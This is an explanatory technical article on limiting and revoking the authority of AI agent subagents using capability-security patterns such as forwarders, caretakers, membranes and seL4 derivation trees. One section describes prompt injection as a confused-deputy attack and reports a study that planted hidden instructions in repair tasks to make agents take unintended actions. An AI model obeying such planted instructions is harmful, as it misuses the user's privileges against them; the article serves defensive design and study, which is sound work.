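# Limiting and revoking the authority of spawned subagents with caretakers, membranes and accountable delegation

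## How authority passes from an agent to its subagents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. Many agents can also start other agents, called subagents. The parent agent gives each subagent a task and some initial access to files, commands and services, and the subagent may start subagents of its own. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, subagents can run up to three layers below the main conversation by default, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, allows one layer unless the user raises the limit, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

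Whoever starts a subagent gives it some authority, usually wanting to give no more than the job requires. Security engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1966 Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described the capability, an access right that one program can pass to another. Programmers later built patterns on it, such as the caretaker and the membrane, for narrowing a grant, revoking it and recording who is responsible for its use. How well these patterns work for subagents depends on assumptions about how authority moves, and agent software often fails to meet those assumptions.

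For example, a coordinator that can read and write a code repository and send mail might spawn a reviewer, which needs to read the repository. The reviewer finds a badly laid-out file and spawns a formatter, which needs that one file. The formatter reads the text and returns a tidied version in its report. This arrangement is ordinary. Anthropic's documentation has a sample code reviewer with three tools, all for reading and searching files, and mentions a reviewer that dispatches a verifier for each finding. OpenAI's documentation has a sample reviewer that runs in a read-only sandbox.

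### Capabilities

*Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper by Miller and Shapiro, shows what a capability is by comparing two Unix commands that do the same job.

The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two strings. To turn them into files, `cp` has to look the names up in the user's file system, and since the user might type any name at all, `cp` must be able to read and write every file that the user can. The least authority it can work with is all of the user's authority over files. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same effect, but here the shell opens both files first and passes `cat` the two open files. They are all it needs. (On a real Unix system `cat` runs with the user's full authority anyway. It would do this job just as well without it.)

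An open file passed along like this is close to a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and permits its holder to use it, whereas a file name only identifies the object. Coding agents mostly work like `cp`. The model writes a path or a command as a string, and the harness acts on it with the user's privileges.

In the object-capability model, every program or resource is an object, and objects affect one another only by sending messages along references they hold. A message can carry references. Most object-oriented languages already come close to this, but the model also forbids objects to forge references, access another object's private state, or communicate through global variables. C++ does not qualify because a program can forge a reference by turning an integer into a pointer.

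### How an object comes to hold a capability

With these prohibitions in place, there are few ways for access to spread. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, finds four by which an object Bob can come to hold a reference to an object Carol:

- By initial conditions: Bob already has the reference when the analysis begins.
- By parenthood: Bob creates Carol, and at that moment is the only object with a reference to it.
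- By endowment: a third object, Alice, already has a reference to Carol, creates Bob, and puts that reference into Bob's starting state.
- By introduction: Alice has references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message containing the one to Carol.

It follows that "only connectivity begets connectivity", meaning that all access derives from earlier access. If no reference joins two groups of objects, none ever will, because no object can reach both groups to introduce them. If a few objects bridge the groups, any further connection depends on what those objects do.

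Alice can introduce Bob to Carol only if she has access to both. This requirement makes it possible to contain a program. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro) contrasts it with the popular picture of capabilities as keys, which a holder can copy for anyone. In the object-capability model, someone who distrusts Bob can keep Alice from delegating to it by never giving Alice a reference to Bob.

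The rule does not cover data such as numbers and text, which convey knowledge. Any object that can work out or copy a private key has it. A capability system therefore has to keep references separate from data, and a password or access token written out as text does not get the protection that references get. This is a problem for subagents, which communicate largely in text, because a token included in a subagent's report also reaches the agent above it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study that had command-line coding agents read a secret, reports that the Codex agent printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code's agent in four of five, while the agent in Google's Gemini CLI masked it every time.

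### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program may do directly with the references it holds, from authority, which is every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs that act for it. Suppose Alice can read a password file and Bob cannot. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission to.

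The reviewer has no permission to write to the repository, but if the coordinator applies whatever patch the reviewer recommends, the reviewer still has authority to change it. The formatter has that authority too if the reviewer passes the formatter's text along unaltered. A list of each agent's tools would not show that either agent has this authority.

Miller draws a practical conclusion for anyone checking whether a policy is safe. Write *P* for all the permissions that programs will eventually hold and *A* for all the authority they will eventually have. Every permission brings authority with it, so *P* ⊆ *A*, and an analysis that finds no danger in *P* may miss a danger in *A*. Nobody can in general compute *A* itself, since it depends on how every program behaves. What an analyst can compute is a larger set that is certain to contain it:

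*A* ⊆ *B* ⊆ *T*

The outer set, *T*, comes from the connections alone, on the assumption that each program does everything its references allow. It is easy to calculate but very pessimistic. Under *T*, the formatter in the example may be able to send mail, because a path of messages leads from the formatter through the reviewer to the coordinator. The middle set, *B*, is tighter because it reflects how some trusted programs actually behave.

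It is hard for an analyst to treat a coordinator agent as "trusted" when it is a language model, because what it does with a report depends on how the report is worded. Any useful tightening of the limits on authority will have to come from ordinary code that sits between the agents and is short enough to understand.

### From objects to spawned agents

The four routes apply fairly well to spawning. The user's grant to the coordinator is the initial condition. The coordinator gains a way to reach the reviewer by creating it. The access it gives the reviewer at creation is the endowment, and any access the reviewer receives later comes by introduction. So the reviewer can start with no more access than the coordinator has, and the formatter with no more than the reviewer has.

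Some research systems enforce this directly. In *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, a parent asks the harness to spawn a child under a stated grant, and the harness refuses any request that exceeds the parent's own. A parent can lend its child no more computing budget than it has left, and the loan returns when the child retires. The human's grant sits at the root, where no agent can write to it. Even so, a descendant can have access outside the grant recorded for the root, starting one level down, because a child also receives its parent's own version-control references, which the parent's recorded grant does not list. In Miller's terms this looks like parenthood, a source of access that a record of the initial endowments will miss.

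A parent's power to grant can also differ from its power to act. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a harness that fixes a ceiling on authority for the whole task before any agent reads the repository. A coordinator that can only read may still give a subagent write access if the ceiling includes it. When a coordinator requests a grant, the harness keeps each requested item that an item in the ceiling covers and drops the rest.

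### Ambient authority

All of this assumes that a subagent has no other way to reach things, but in most systems it has one. Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". When a Unix program calls `open()` on a file name, it presents no credential, and the call succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. A subagent that runs under the user's account, or that can read a token the whole session shares, has ambient authority even if its list of tools is short.

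*Ring-0 by Default* tested nine combinations of command-line agent and operating mode. In all 45 runs, the subagent could write outside the workspace if and only if its parent could, so spawning alone did not reduce this authority.

The defaults in several frameworks point the same way:

- In Claude Code, a subagent gets every tool available to subagents unless its definition lists fewer.
- OpenClaw, another agent framework, gives subagents everything except the tools for managing sessions, so that they have shell and file access whatever their role, as *When Child Inherits* (2026) found.
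- OpenCode passes on only the parent's prohibitions, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents.

A user can narrow these defaults for a subagent, but the parent session's settings may override the restriction. Codex reapplies the parent session's live settings to each child, including the choice to run without approvals, even if the child's own configuration file sets a different default. Claude Code ignores a subagent's own permission mode when permission prompts are off in the main conversation.

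Cutting the tool list also leaves much of a subagent's authority in place. In *Metis* (2026), a runtime that checks agents' tool calls, a child gets only the tools that appear in its parent's set and in two allowlists, minus those on a denylist. (A missing allowlist counts as no restriction.) The child therefore can't get a tool its parent lacks. It can also work in a separate copy of the repository, but the copy isolates only its writes there. Network access, host resources and credentials stay shared. If the reviewer can run a shell command on a machine where the mail password is stored, it can send mail, even though the coordinator never granted it that authority.

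### The confused deputy

A second problem with ambient authority affects programs that act for others. Miller and colleagues define a deputy as a program that manages authority from more than one source, and a confused deputy as one that someone has manipulated into misusing its authority. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at a timesharing company about eleven years earlier.

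The company's compiler collected usage statistics, and the operators gave it a licence to write any file in its home directory so that it could record them. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user supplied the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing information was lost.

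Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped for long, since other sensitive files could be added to the directory later. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one reference to the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a reference to it. Miller and colleagues concede that a deputy can still go wrong if it tries every capability it holds until one works, but it can at least keep them separate.

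A coding agent is in much the same position as the compiler. Bouras and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, as a confused-deputy problem. The harness has the user's privileges, and the model, influenced by the hidden text, chooses what to use them on. They planted such instructions in small repair tasks given to a team of four agents. The planted action took effect in 47 of 75 runs when every agent had ambient authority, in 33 when all four shared one policy limited to the task, and in 3 when each agent had its own grant. The test was narrow, with five small Python projects and a single model, but the difference between 33 and 3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

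CapScope is not an object-capability system, as its designers acknowledge. The model still names files by strings, and a reference monitor (a component outside the model that checks every action before it takes effect) looks up each request in the agent's table. An injected instruction can therefore still misuse whatever the table allows.

### Two questions about the chain

A subagent can end up with more authority than anyone intended. The formatter might find a shared credential, or receive a wider grant than its job required. Another agent might give it access to something new, or act on its behalf without realizing it. One agent might also collect several grants that are harmless individually but risky in combination. Even a reviewer with narrow authority is a concern if it can spawn subagents. Claude Code's subagents draw on the tools of the main conversation, which may be why Anthropic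 advises withholding the spawning tool from a reviewer that should stay read-only.

An ordinary reference gives the coordinator no way to take back a grant after the reviewer has passed it on. Miller describes the access it gives as unconditional, full and perpetual. The coordinator gave read access to the reviewer, and the reviewer gave one file to the formatter. The coordinator may hold no reference to the formatter or even know that it exists, and deleting the reviewer's copy would leave the formatter's in place. To be able to withdraw the grant, the coordinator must build in a way to do so before handing over the reference.

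## Forwarders and caretakers

Capability systems have no way to weaken an ordinary reference or make it expire, so a coordinator that wants to grant less has to hand over a reference to a forwarder, a small object that passes messages on to the repository. In an agent system, the harness would hold the forwarder for the reviewer and offer its methods to the model as tools.

### Filtering forwarders

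Suppose the repository is a JavaScript object with two methods, `read(path)` and `write(path, text)`. A read-only version takes a few lines:

```js
function makeReadOnly(repo) {
  return {
    read(path) { return repo.read(path); }
  };
}
```

The function returns an object with a single method. The variable `repo` is local to the function, and JavaScript doesn't let outside code reach it, so whoever holds the new object can use it to read files but not to write them. Miller and Shapiro call this a filtering facet. They treat restricted access in general the same way. For example, they describe read-only access to a password file as access to a different object that responds only to queries.

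Attenuation means granting a delegate less authority than the grantor holds, and a forwarder can attenuate by any rule a programmer can write. It might check the path, refuse large files, stop after a hundred calls, or work only during the task. It can also fill in part of the request. The formatter needs only one file, so its forwarder can have a `read()` method that takes no path and always fetches that file. This prevents the formatter from requesting the wrong file, whether by mistake or because an attacker changed the file name.

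A forwarder doesn't require a special programming language. Miller and Shapiro note that under Unix it could be a separate process that takes requests from a socket and carries out the acceptable ones with the grantor's permissions.

### The caretaker

The read-only forwarder is as permanent as the reference it replaces. For a revocable grant the coordinator needs a forwarder that it can switch off, and the usual construction is a pair of objects that share one variable:

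```js
function makeCaretaker(target) {
  const caretaker = {
    send(method, ...args) { return target[method](...args); }
  };
  const revoker = {
    revoke() { target = null; }
  };
  return [caretaker, revoker];
}

const [forReviewer, cutReviewer] = makeCaretaker(makeReadOnly(repo));
```

The coordinator gives `forReviewer` to the reviewer and keeps `cutReviewer`. When the reviewer calls `forReviewer.send("read", "README")`, the caretaker looks up the current value of `target`, which is the read-only forwarder, and calls its `read` method. The caretaker and the revoker share the `target` variable. When the coordinator calls `cutReviewer.revoke()`, the revoker sets `target` to null, and the reviewer's next call fails because null has no methods.

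Miller and Shapiro wrote their caretaker in E, a language designed around capabilities. It handles any message, whatever its name, so the reviewer can use it exactly as it would use the repository. The `send` method above does the same job more crudely.

They credit the pattern to Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendable Operating Systems*, a thesis on the conflict between handing out access freely and revoking it later. Redell was less enthusiastic than they are. He described the caretaker as a standard escape hatch in protection systems but complained that it was slow, because in the systems he had in mind, calling a caretaker to read a piece of memory could take far longer than the read itself. He also pointed out that when several programs share one caretaker but deserve different treatment, the caretaker must tell its callers apart, and its author ends up rebuilding the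 system's own protection machinery inside it. His solution was to make a separate caretaker for each set of privileges, which for the coordinator means one per subagent.

Revocation can be partial. Redell suggested that a grantor whose trust declines can give the caretaker a weaker capability. In the code above, this would take one more method on the revoker, to set `target` to another object. A coordinator could start a subagent with write access and later swap in the read-only forwarder, while the subagent kept using the same caretaker.

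A caretaker can also revoke itself after a fixed time. *Revokable Capabilities*, a page on a programmers' wiki, argues that no timeout is right, because a long one gives an attacker too much time and one short enough to prevent that interferes with legitimate work. Operations still in progress when the time runs out are a particular nuisance, since they will occur in normal use. I expect the problem to be worse for subagents, because their running time is hard to predict.

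Revocation cannot recover what the holder has already obtained. The reviewer keeps any text it has read, and a call that has already passed the caretaker may still finish.

The pattern also works for capabilities that are not object references. In *Comparing capability systems* (2026), an online exchange between Karp and Miller, Karp remarks that caretakers are an option for any capability system. The systems under discussion used random strings, such as OAuth tokens, as capabilities. A small web service could keep the real token for a code-hosting site, issue the reviewer a substitute, and pass requests on until the coordinator revokes the substitute. If the reviewer copied the substitute into a report, anyone who read the report could use the service, but revoking the substitute would stop them all.

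### Stacking caretakers

The reviewer now wants to give the formatter one file, and it can use the same function:

```js
const oneFile = {
  read() { return forReviewer.send("read", "src/layout.py"); }
};
const [forFormatter, cutFormatter] = makeCaretaker(oneFile);
```

The formatter receives `forFormatter`, and each of its calls takes this route:

```
formatter → caretaker 2 → one-file filter → caretaker 1 → read-only filter → repository
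```

The coordinator can cut the route at caretaker 1, which ends access for both the reviewer and the formatter. The reviewer can cut it at caretaker 2, which ends only the formatter's access. The formatter has no revoker, although it could make one for any subagent of its own.

Revoking caretaker 1 also cuts off the formatter, which has no other way to reach the repository. Caretaker 2 still forwards the formatter's request, but the request fails at caretaker 1, where `target` is null. The coordinator doesn't need the reviewer's cooperation, and it doesn't need to find the formatter or even know that it exists. If the reviewer had passed `forReviewer` directly to the formatter instead of making a second caretaker, the coordinator's revoker would still have stopped both of them, but the reviewer would have been unable to cut off the formatter separately.

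In this arrangement the coordinator can't stop the formatter alone. But a revoker is an ordinary object, so the reviewer can pass `cutFormatter` up to the coordinator. In a similar case that Redell calls bill collecting, an owner lets a collection agency cut off a customer's access. The owner makes the agency's power revocable too, in case it later reaches an agreement with the customer.

The same structure explains why the formatter can't remove a restriction from above. It holds a reference to caretaker 2 and to nothing further along the route. It can put more forwarders in front of caretaker 2, but it can't take any away behind it. Write *F*ᵢ for the set of repository operations that the forwarders made for the *i*-th grant would allow through. Along this route, an agent at depth *n* can cause at most the operations in

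*F*₁ ∩ *F*₂ ∩ … ∩ *F*ₙ

and each further grant can only leave that set the same or shrink it. If the reviewer built the formatter a forwarder with a `write` method, the call would get as far as the read-only filter and fail there. The limit applies to this route alone. An agent that obtained a second reference to the repository from somewhere else would keep it, with whatever rights came with it, after the coordinator had cut this one.

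Each layer of delegation adds messages to a call. The coordinator is at depth 0, the reviewer at 1 and the formatter at 2. If each grant has one caretaker and one filter, a call from an agent at depth *n* passes through 2*n* forwarders and takes 2*n* + 1 messages to reach the repository, so the formatter's call takes five. Merging each filter with its caretaker reduces the number of messages to *n* + 1. Claude Code allows three layers by default, and a call from the third takes seven messages, or four with merging. The answer returns through the same forwarders.

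Inside one program these are ordinary function calls, too fast to notice next to the seconds a language model takes to choose its next action. They matter more if the forwarders run on different machines, because each hop then adds a network trip and another possible point of failure. For example, if caretaker 2 ran in the reviewer's process, shutting down the reviewer would also cut off the formatter, even if nobody intended that. A harness that runs all the forwarders itself avoids this.

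On hardware where a capability protects a piece of memory, following a chain of forwarders slows access considerably. In *Improving security and performance for capability systems*, Karger (1988) suggested caching the result so that most accesses would skip the chain. The system must then clear the cached entry when someone revokes a link, or the revoked access will keep working.

### The claim that capabilities cannot be revoked

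Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that in systems where capabilities are unforgeable references, "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". The claim is plausible because a program needs only the reference for access, and only the holder can get rid of it. Both are true of the code above. After the coordinator calls `cutReviewer.revoke()`, the reviewer still has its reference to caretaker 1 and can send it any number of messages.

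Miller and Shapiro answer by distinguishing permission from authority. The reviewer only ever had permission to use the caretaker, not the repository, and it still has that permission, so its permissions have not changed. Its authority over the repository depended on how the caretaker behaved and ended when that behaviour changed. Miller and Shapiro argue that Chander and colleagues had analysed only permission. They add that, as far as they know, nobody who called revocation impossible had pointed to a flaw in Redell's reasoning.

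I think this reply succeeds, but it shows only that a grantor can make a revocable grant, not that it can revoke any grant it has made. The 2001 claim is correct for a plain reference that has already been given out. The remaining remedies are blunt. Redell mentions copying the object and destroying the original, which cuts off everyone who held a reference to it.

So the coordinator has to decide in advance. Redell conceded that this was a fair complaint about his own design too, and recommended making a grant revocable whenever there was any doubt about the recipient, because partial trust usually rests on incomplete knowledge and may change as the grantor learns more. By that standard, a coordinator should make nearly every grant to a subagent revocable, since the subagent's behaviour depends on text that nobody has read yet.

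The reply also relies on someone having read the caretaker's code, because the connections alone don't rule out that caretaker 1 will hand the reviewer its own reference to the repository. Fortunately, the code is about ten lines long and is the same for every grant.

### Listing who has access

Karger and Herbert raised a different objection in 1984. A security officer investigating an incident needs to know who has access to the compromised object, so Karger and Herbert proposed giving the officer a list of every program with permission to use it. For the repository in the example, that list would contain the coordinator and the read-only filter but not the reviewer or the formatter, the two most likely suspects.

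Miller and Shapiro accept that the list would be incomplete. They say the grantor has "inadvertently thwarted" the officer by restricting a delegate as it should. They conclude that the fault lies in analysing permissions alone, because this becomes useless once programs follow good security practice, even if nobody acts maliciously or makes a mistake.

That is a good argument against Karger and Herbert's list, but it doesn't answer the officer's question. An officer with a complete map of references could trace the route backwards from the repository to the formatter. The trace would also turn up every other program with a path of references to the repository, even if the objects along the path would not pass its requests on. To tell which programs could actually reach the repository, the officer would have to read each forwarder's code. If the forwarders belong to different organisations,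 a complete map may not exist.

The officer can stop the damage without a list of the agents below caretaker 1, because revoking there cuts them all off. Finding out which agent caused the damage is harder. A plain caretaker keeps no log, and every request reaches the repository from the same read-only filter, whichever agent began it. Identifying the agent would require forwarders that record who used each grant, as those in the Horton protocol do.

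### When the target returns a reference to itself

A caretaker stops messages that pass through it. It has no effect on a reference that comes back in an answer. Suppose the coordinator wants to lend the reviewer full use of the repository for a while, so it leaves out the filter, and suppose the repository has a third method that selects a branch:

```js
const repo = {
  read(path) { /* ... */ },
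  write(path, text) { /* ... */ },
  useBranch(name) { this.branch = name; return this; }
};

const [forReviewer, cutReviewer] = makeCaretaker(repo);

const direct = forReviewer.send("useBranch", "main");
cutReviewer.revoke();
direct.write("app.py", "...");   // still works
```

The last line of `useBranch` returns the repository itself. JavaScript programmers often write methods this way so that callers can chain calls. The caretaker passes the returned value to the reviewer unchanged, so the reviewer gets the direct, permanent reference that the coordinator was trying to withhold, and keeps it even after the caretaker is revoked.

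Miller and Shapiro mention in a footnote that their simple caretaker assumes the target won't give its clients direct access to itself. This assumption is easy to break by accident. The repository might pass a reference to itself when it notifies an object that the reviewer has registered for updates. Or it might have an `open` method that returns a file object. That object isn't the repository, but the reviewer can keep writing through it after the coordinator has revoked everything else.

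The earlier chain is safe from this because `read` returns only text, which carries no references. Anyone who adds a method to the forwarder has to check that the chain is still safe. A membrane makes that check unnecessary by wrapping every reference that crosses it, which a plain caretaker does not do.

Most agent tools return text, which can't contain object references in the strict sense but can still grant access that bypasses a caretaker. For example, a storage tool behind a caretaker may return a signed download link. Anyone who has the link can use it without going through the caretaker until the storage service stops accepting it.

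### Revocation in a kernel

Redell preferred to build revocation into the operating system. He arranged the capabilities for each object in a family tree. When a program copied a capability, it could give the copy the same standing as the original or make it the original's child. Revoking a privilege from a capability also removed that privilege from all the capability's descendants.

seL4, a small operating-system kernel in use today, keeps a comparable record in a capability derivation tree, which tracks which capability came from which (Grosvenor and Walker, *seL4 Reference Manual*, 2026). The kernel stores every program's capabilities in tables, and a program refers to a capability by its place in a table. The Mint operation makes a new capability from an existing one, with the same rights or fewer. If the caller requests more rights than the source has, the kernel silently reduces the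 request. The Revoke operation deletes every capability derived from the one the caller specifies and, in normal use, leaves that one intact.

seL4 needs no forwarder to revoke a capability. A program that holds a derived capability uses the object directly, without the *n* extra hops, no matter how many times the capability has been passed on. Revoke deletes the capability from the holder's table. Miller and Shapiro had to argue that withdrawing authority is enough even though the holder keeps the permission. seL4 removes the permission too, so it is a more direct counterexample to the 2001 claim, although it depends on a kernel that can modify every program's table.

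The main drawback is a limit on who can revoke. One of Redell's goals was to let anyone who passes on a capability, not just the object's owner, take it back. Stacked caretakers allow this at any depth, but seL4 generally does not. In seL4, an original capability can have one level of derived capabilities, and a copy of a derived capability becomes its sibling. If the coordinator holds the original, the reviewer holds a copy derived from it, and the formatter holds a copy of the reviewer's, the coordinator's Revoke deletes both copies, but the reviewer's Revoke does not affect the formatter's.

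In *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities?*, Jones asked the kernel's developers about this case on their mailing list. He noted that an early design had allowed many levels of derived capabilities, with a technical limit of 128 that had caused no trouble in practice. He wondered whether security concerns or difficulties with verification had led to the change.

Endpoints, the channels through which seL4 programs send one another messages, are an exception because they allow one more level of revocation. This would cover the example if the repository were a server program behind an endpoint. The coordinator could then mint the reviewer a capability with a badge, a mark that identifies it. The kernel treats a newly badged capability as an original, so the reviewer could revoke the formatter's copy. The formatter, like the reviewer without a badged capability, could pass its access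 on to a subagent but couldn't use Revoke to take it back.

Endpoints also let the grantor control further delegation. The Grant right on an endpoint capability lets its holder send capabilities through the channel. A holder with neither Grant nor a weaker right that covers replies can send only data. A coordinator could therefore let the reviewer and the formatter exchange messages while preventing the reviewer from passing its access along.

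Revoking takes more work in the kernel than with a caretaker. The caretaker's revoker changes one variable, however many agents depend on it. The kernel has to delete each derived capability in turn and destroy any object that loses its last capability. Grosvenor and Walker say that a Revoke stops partway if it deletes the thread carrying it out or the storage containing the capability it started from. They say that programmers can and should arrange their systems so that neither happens.

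The kernel's rights are also coarse. The rights to a page of memory are reading and writing, and those to an endpoint concern sending and receiving. No combination of them can limit a holder to one file in a repository or to ten messages. To enforce such limits, a designer has to put a filtering forwarder in front of the object again. This brings back some of Karger and Herbert's problem, because the derivation tree records who holds a capability to the forwarder but not what the forwarder does for them.

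An agent harness that gives each subagent a forwarder can revoke authority at every level without keeping a central record. A harness that checks requests against a table of grants, as CapScope does, is closer to seL4. It can withdraw a grant by deleting a row, and each request takes one lookup, however deep the chain of delegation. But to withdraw the grants derived from it as well, the harness must have recorded which grant each one came from.

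## Membranes

A membrane is a forwarder that wraps every capability passing through it in either direction, so its policy applies to everything the holder reaches through it. The coordinator therefore doesn't have to foresee every method that might return a reference, as it would with a caretaker, which lets those references through unwrapped.

### The algorithm

Imagine a boundary with the repository on the inside and the reviewer on the outside. At first only one reference crosses it, a wrapper around the repository that the coordinator gives to the reviewer. When anyone calls a method through a wrapper, the membrane applies these rules to each argument, and then to the result or error:

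1. Data, such as text or a number, crosses unchanged.
2. When a capability leaves the inside, the recipient gets a wrapper around it.
3. When a capability enters from the outside, the recipient also gets a wrapper.
4. When a wrapper comes back to the side its original lives on, the membrane hands over the original.
5. When the same object crosses again, the recipient gets the same wrapper as before.
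6. Every wrapper checks one shared switch before it forwards anything.

In JavaScript this takes about thirty lines:

```js
function makeMembrane(target) {
  let enabled = true;
  const outward = new WeakMap();
  const inward = new WeakMap();

  // "there" is the table for this direction, "back" for the other
  function cross(value, there, back) {
    if (Object(value) !== value) return value;      // rule 1
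    if (there.has(value)) return there.get(value);  // rules 4 and 5

    const wrapper = new Proxy({}, {                 // rules 2 and 3
      get(unused, method) {
        return (...args) => {
          if (!enabled) throw new Error("revoked"); // rule 6
          const passed = args.map(a => cross(a, back, there));
          try {
            return cross(value[method](...passed), there, back);
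          } catch (error) {
            throw cross(error, there, back);
          }
        };
      }
    });
    there.set(value, wrapper);
    back.set(wrapper, value);
    return wrapper;
  }

  return [
    cross(target, outward, inward),
    { revoke() { enabled = false; } }
  ];
}
```

A `Proxy` is a JavaScript object whose behaviour a programmer defines, so the reviewer can call `read` on a wrapper as it would on the object it wraps. The sketch handles only ordinary method calls.

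Rule 3 is the least obvious. Suppose the reviewer registers a listener, and the repository later calls `listener.changed(branch)`. If the repository held the listener directly, that call would bypass the membrane and deliver an unwrapped branch. Because the repository holds a wrapper around the listener, the call passes through the membrane, which wraps the branch before the listener receives it. Errors must also be wrapped, since an error object can carry a reference to whatever raised it.

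The two tables implement rules 4 and 5. In *On the design of the ECMAScript Reflection API*, Van Cutsem and Miller (2012) give a shorter membrane without tables and explain its problems. If an object crosses twice, the recipient gets two wrappers for the same object that compare as different. If the reviewer opens a branch and passes it back in a call to `merge`, the repository receives a wrapper around a wrapper, which it may fail to match to its own branch. They fix both problems with a table for each direction. The code above records every new wrapper in both tables, so a single lookup finds an object's existing wrapper or, if the object is itself a wrapper being passed back, the original.

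Removing a wrapper also removes its checks. According to ezyang's *What is a membrane?*, this is safe because only objects on the original's own side receive it, and they could reach it anyway.

### Revoking a branch

Suppose the repository has a method `openBranch`, which returns a branch object with its own `read` and `write`. The reviewer opens a branch and passes it to the formatter:

```js
const [forReviewer, cutReviewer] = makeMembrane(repo);

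const branch = forReviewer.openBranch("main");  // the reviewer's call
const forFormatter = branch;                    // passed on

forFormatter.read("src/layout.py");             // works
cutReviewer.revoke();
branch.read("src/layout.py");                   // error: revoked
forFormatter.read("src/layout.py");             // error: revoked
```

The coordinator's revoker cut off both the reviewer and the formatter, even though the coordinator had no information about the formatter or the branch the reviewer had opened. This worked because the branch wrapper checks the same `enabled` variable as the repository wrapper.

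A plain caretaker would have leaked here, as it did with `useBranch` in the previous section. The reviewer would have received the real branch, and both agents could have kept writing to it after the revocation. Van Cutsem and Miller treat this kind of leak as an instance of the "two-body problem", in which a reference to an object can bypass its wrapper because the two are separate.

The membrane has no such leak because none of the four ways an object can come to hold a reference, listed in the first section, produces a direct reference across the boundary. At the start, only wrappers join the two sides. An object that the reviewer creates begins on the reviewer's side, and the reviewer can endow it only with references the reviewer already has. An introduction either stays on one side or travels through a wrapper, which wraps whatever it carries.

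This holds even if the repository's code is careless or hostile. A caretaker protects the coordinator from the reviewer as long as the repository behaves well, while a membrane lets the coordinator distrust both. That is useful when the repository is a third-party tool server. The argument assumes that the two sides share nothing else. In ordinary JavaScript they share global objects, where either side could leave a reference for the other to pick up, so a real deployment has to freeze those globals or give each side its own.

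It also assumes that agents hold references. A language model handles only text, so the harness would keep the wrappers and let the model refer to them by labels such as "branch 1". When the reviewer gives the formatter branch 1, the harness should copy the reference into the formatter's own table. If the harness accepted the label from any agent, the label would again work like a file name, and an agent could gain access by guessing it.

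A membrane can enforce policies other than revocation. If the line that checks the switch also refused calls to `write` from outside, the reviewer would have read-only access to the repository, its branches, and any file object that a branch returned. Such a rule is easier to get wrong than a switch, because blocking `write` does not block a method called `delete` or `commit` on an object that the coordinator has never seen. A list of permitted methods is safer, but it breaks some legitimate calls.

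### Nested membranes

In the example so far the reviewer and the formatter are both outside one membrane, so the reviewer can't cut off the formatter alone. To be able to, it makes a second membrane when it spawns the formatter:

```js
const [forFormatter, cutFormatter] = makeMembrane(branch);
```

The `branch` in this line is already a wrapper from the coordinator's membrane. The formatter's calls therefore pass through two wrappers:

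```
formatter → reviewer's membrane → coordinator's membrane → branch
```

Everything the formatter obtains crosses both boundaries too. Suppose branches have a method that returns a file object. The coordinator's membrane wraps the file as it leaves, and the reviewer's membrane then adds a second wrapper around the first. If the formatter passes the file back to the reviewer, the reviewer's membrane removes the outer wrapper. If the reviewer then passes it to the repository, the coordinator's membrane removes the inner wrapper, and the repository receives its original file.

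As with stacked caretakers, the coordinator's revoker stops both agents and the reviewer's stops only the formatter, but each revoker now also covers every object reached through its membrane. If the arguments and result of a call from depth *n* contain *k* references, each reference crosses *n* boundaries, so the membranes do *nk* extra table lookups and create at most *nk* wrappers.

References can also pass between siblings. If the reviewer spawns a tester under a third membrane and passes it an object that the formatter made, the object crosses the formatter's membrane to reach the reviewer, then the tester's membrane to reach the tester. The object is then wrapped twice, and revoking either membrane ends the tester's access to it. Lightning Web Security, a browser sandbox for Salesforce applications, has this arrangement between the sandboxes it creates for each vendor's components.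 According to Salesforce's *Understand How LWS Architecture Affects Component Performance*, a component that uses an object from another vendor's sandbox gets an indirect proxy, which leads to a second proxy in the host page, which leads to the object.

Each membrane keeps its own tables, so an object that passes through two membranes gets a separate wrapper from each. If the coordinator also gives the formatter the branch directly, under a separate membrane, the formatter holds two wrappers for the branch that compare as different, and revoking one leaves the other working.

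### What a membrane cannot take back

Revoking a membrane, like revoking a caretaker, doesn't take back text the reviewer has already read. Van Cutsem and Miller's code lets simple values through unwrapped, with a comment that they provide "only irrevocable knowledge". Passwords and signed links are also simple values, so two conspirators on opposite sides of a membrane can share access by passing text, although they can't pass a reference.

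How much counts as data is partly a design choice. In the sketch above, the membrane wraps a list of files, so the holder loses access to the list on revocation unless it has copied the entries. Many systems copy lists and records instead, because copies are faster to use. Salesforce advises developers to clone large collections into their own sandbox for this reason. The membrane can't revoke a clone, so copying speeds up access but weakens revocation.

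Revocation also doesn't undo what the formatter has already done, such as pushing a commit or sending an email. A call already under way may still finish, and any work the formatter has scheduled may run later.

The last gap is that a membrane controls only the references that cross it, so a subagent may still have access by another route, such as a shell that runs under the user's account.

Revocation can also remove more than the coordinator intended, because it cuts off access in both directions. When the reviewer loses access to the repository, the repository also loses access to the reviewer's listener. If this happens partway through an orderly shutdown, neither can signal the other to release a lock or delete a temporary branch.

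### From KeyKOS to the browser

Mark Miller coined the word "membrane" and published a short implementation in the E language in his doctoral thesis. In a comment on ezyang's article, he credits the concept itself to a 1989 report on KeySAFE, a security design for the capability operating system KeyKOS. He adds that researchers studying contracts, which check the values passed between functions, were working on closely related ideas at about the same time.

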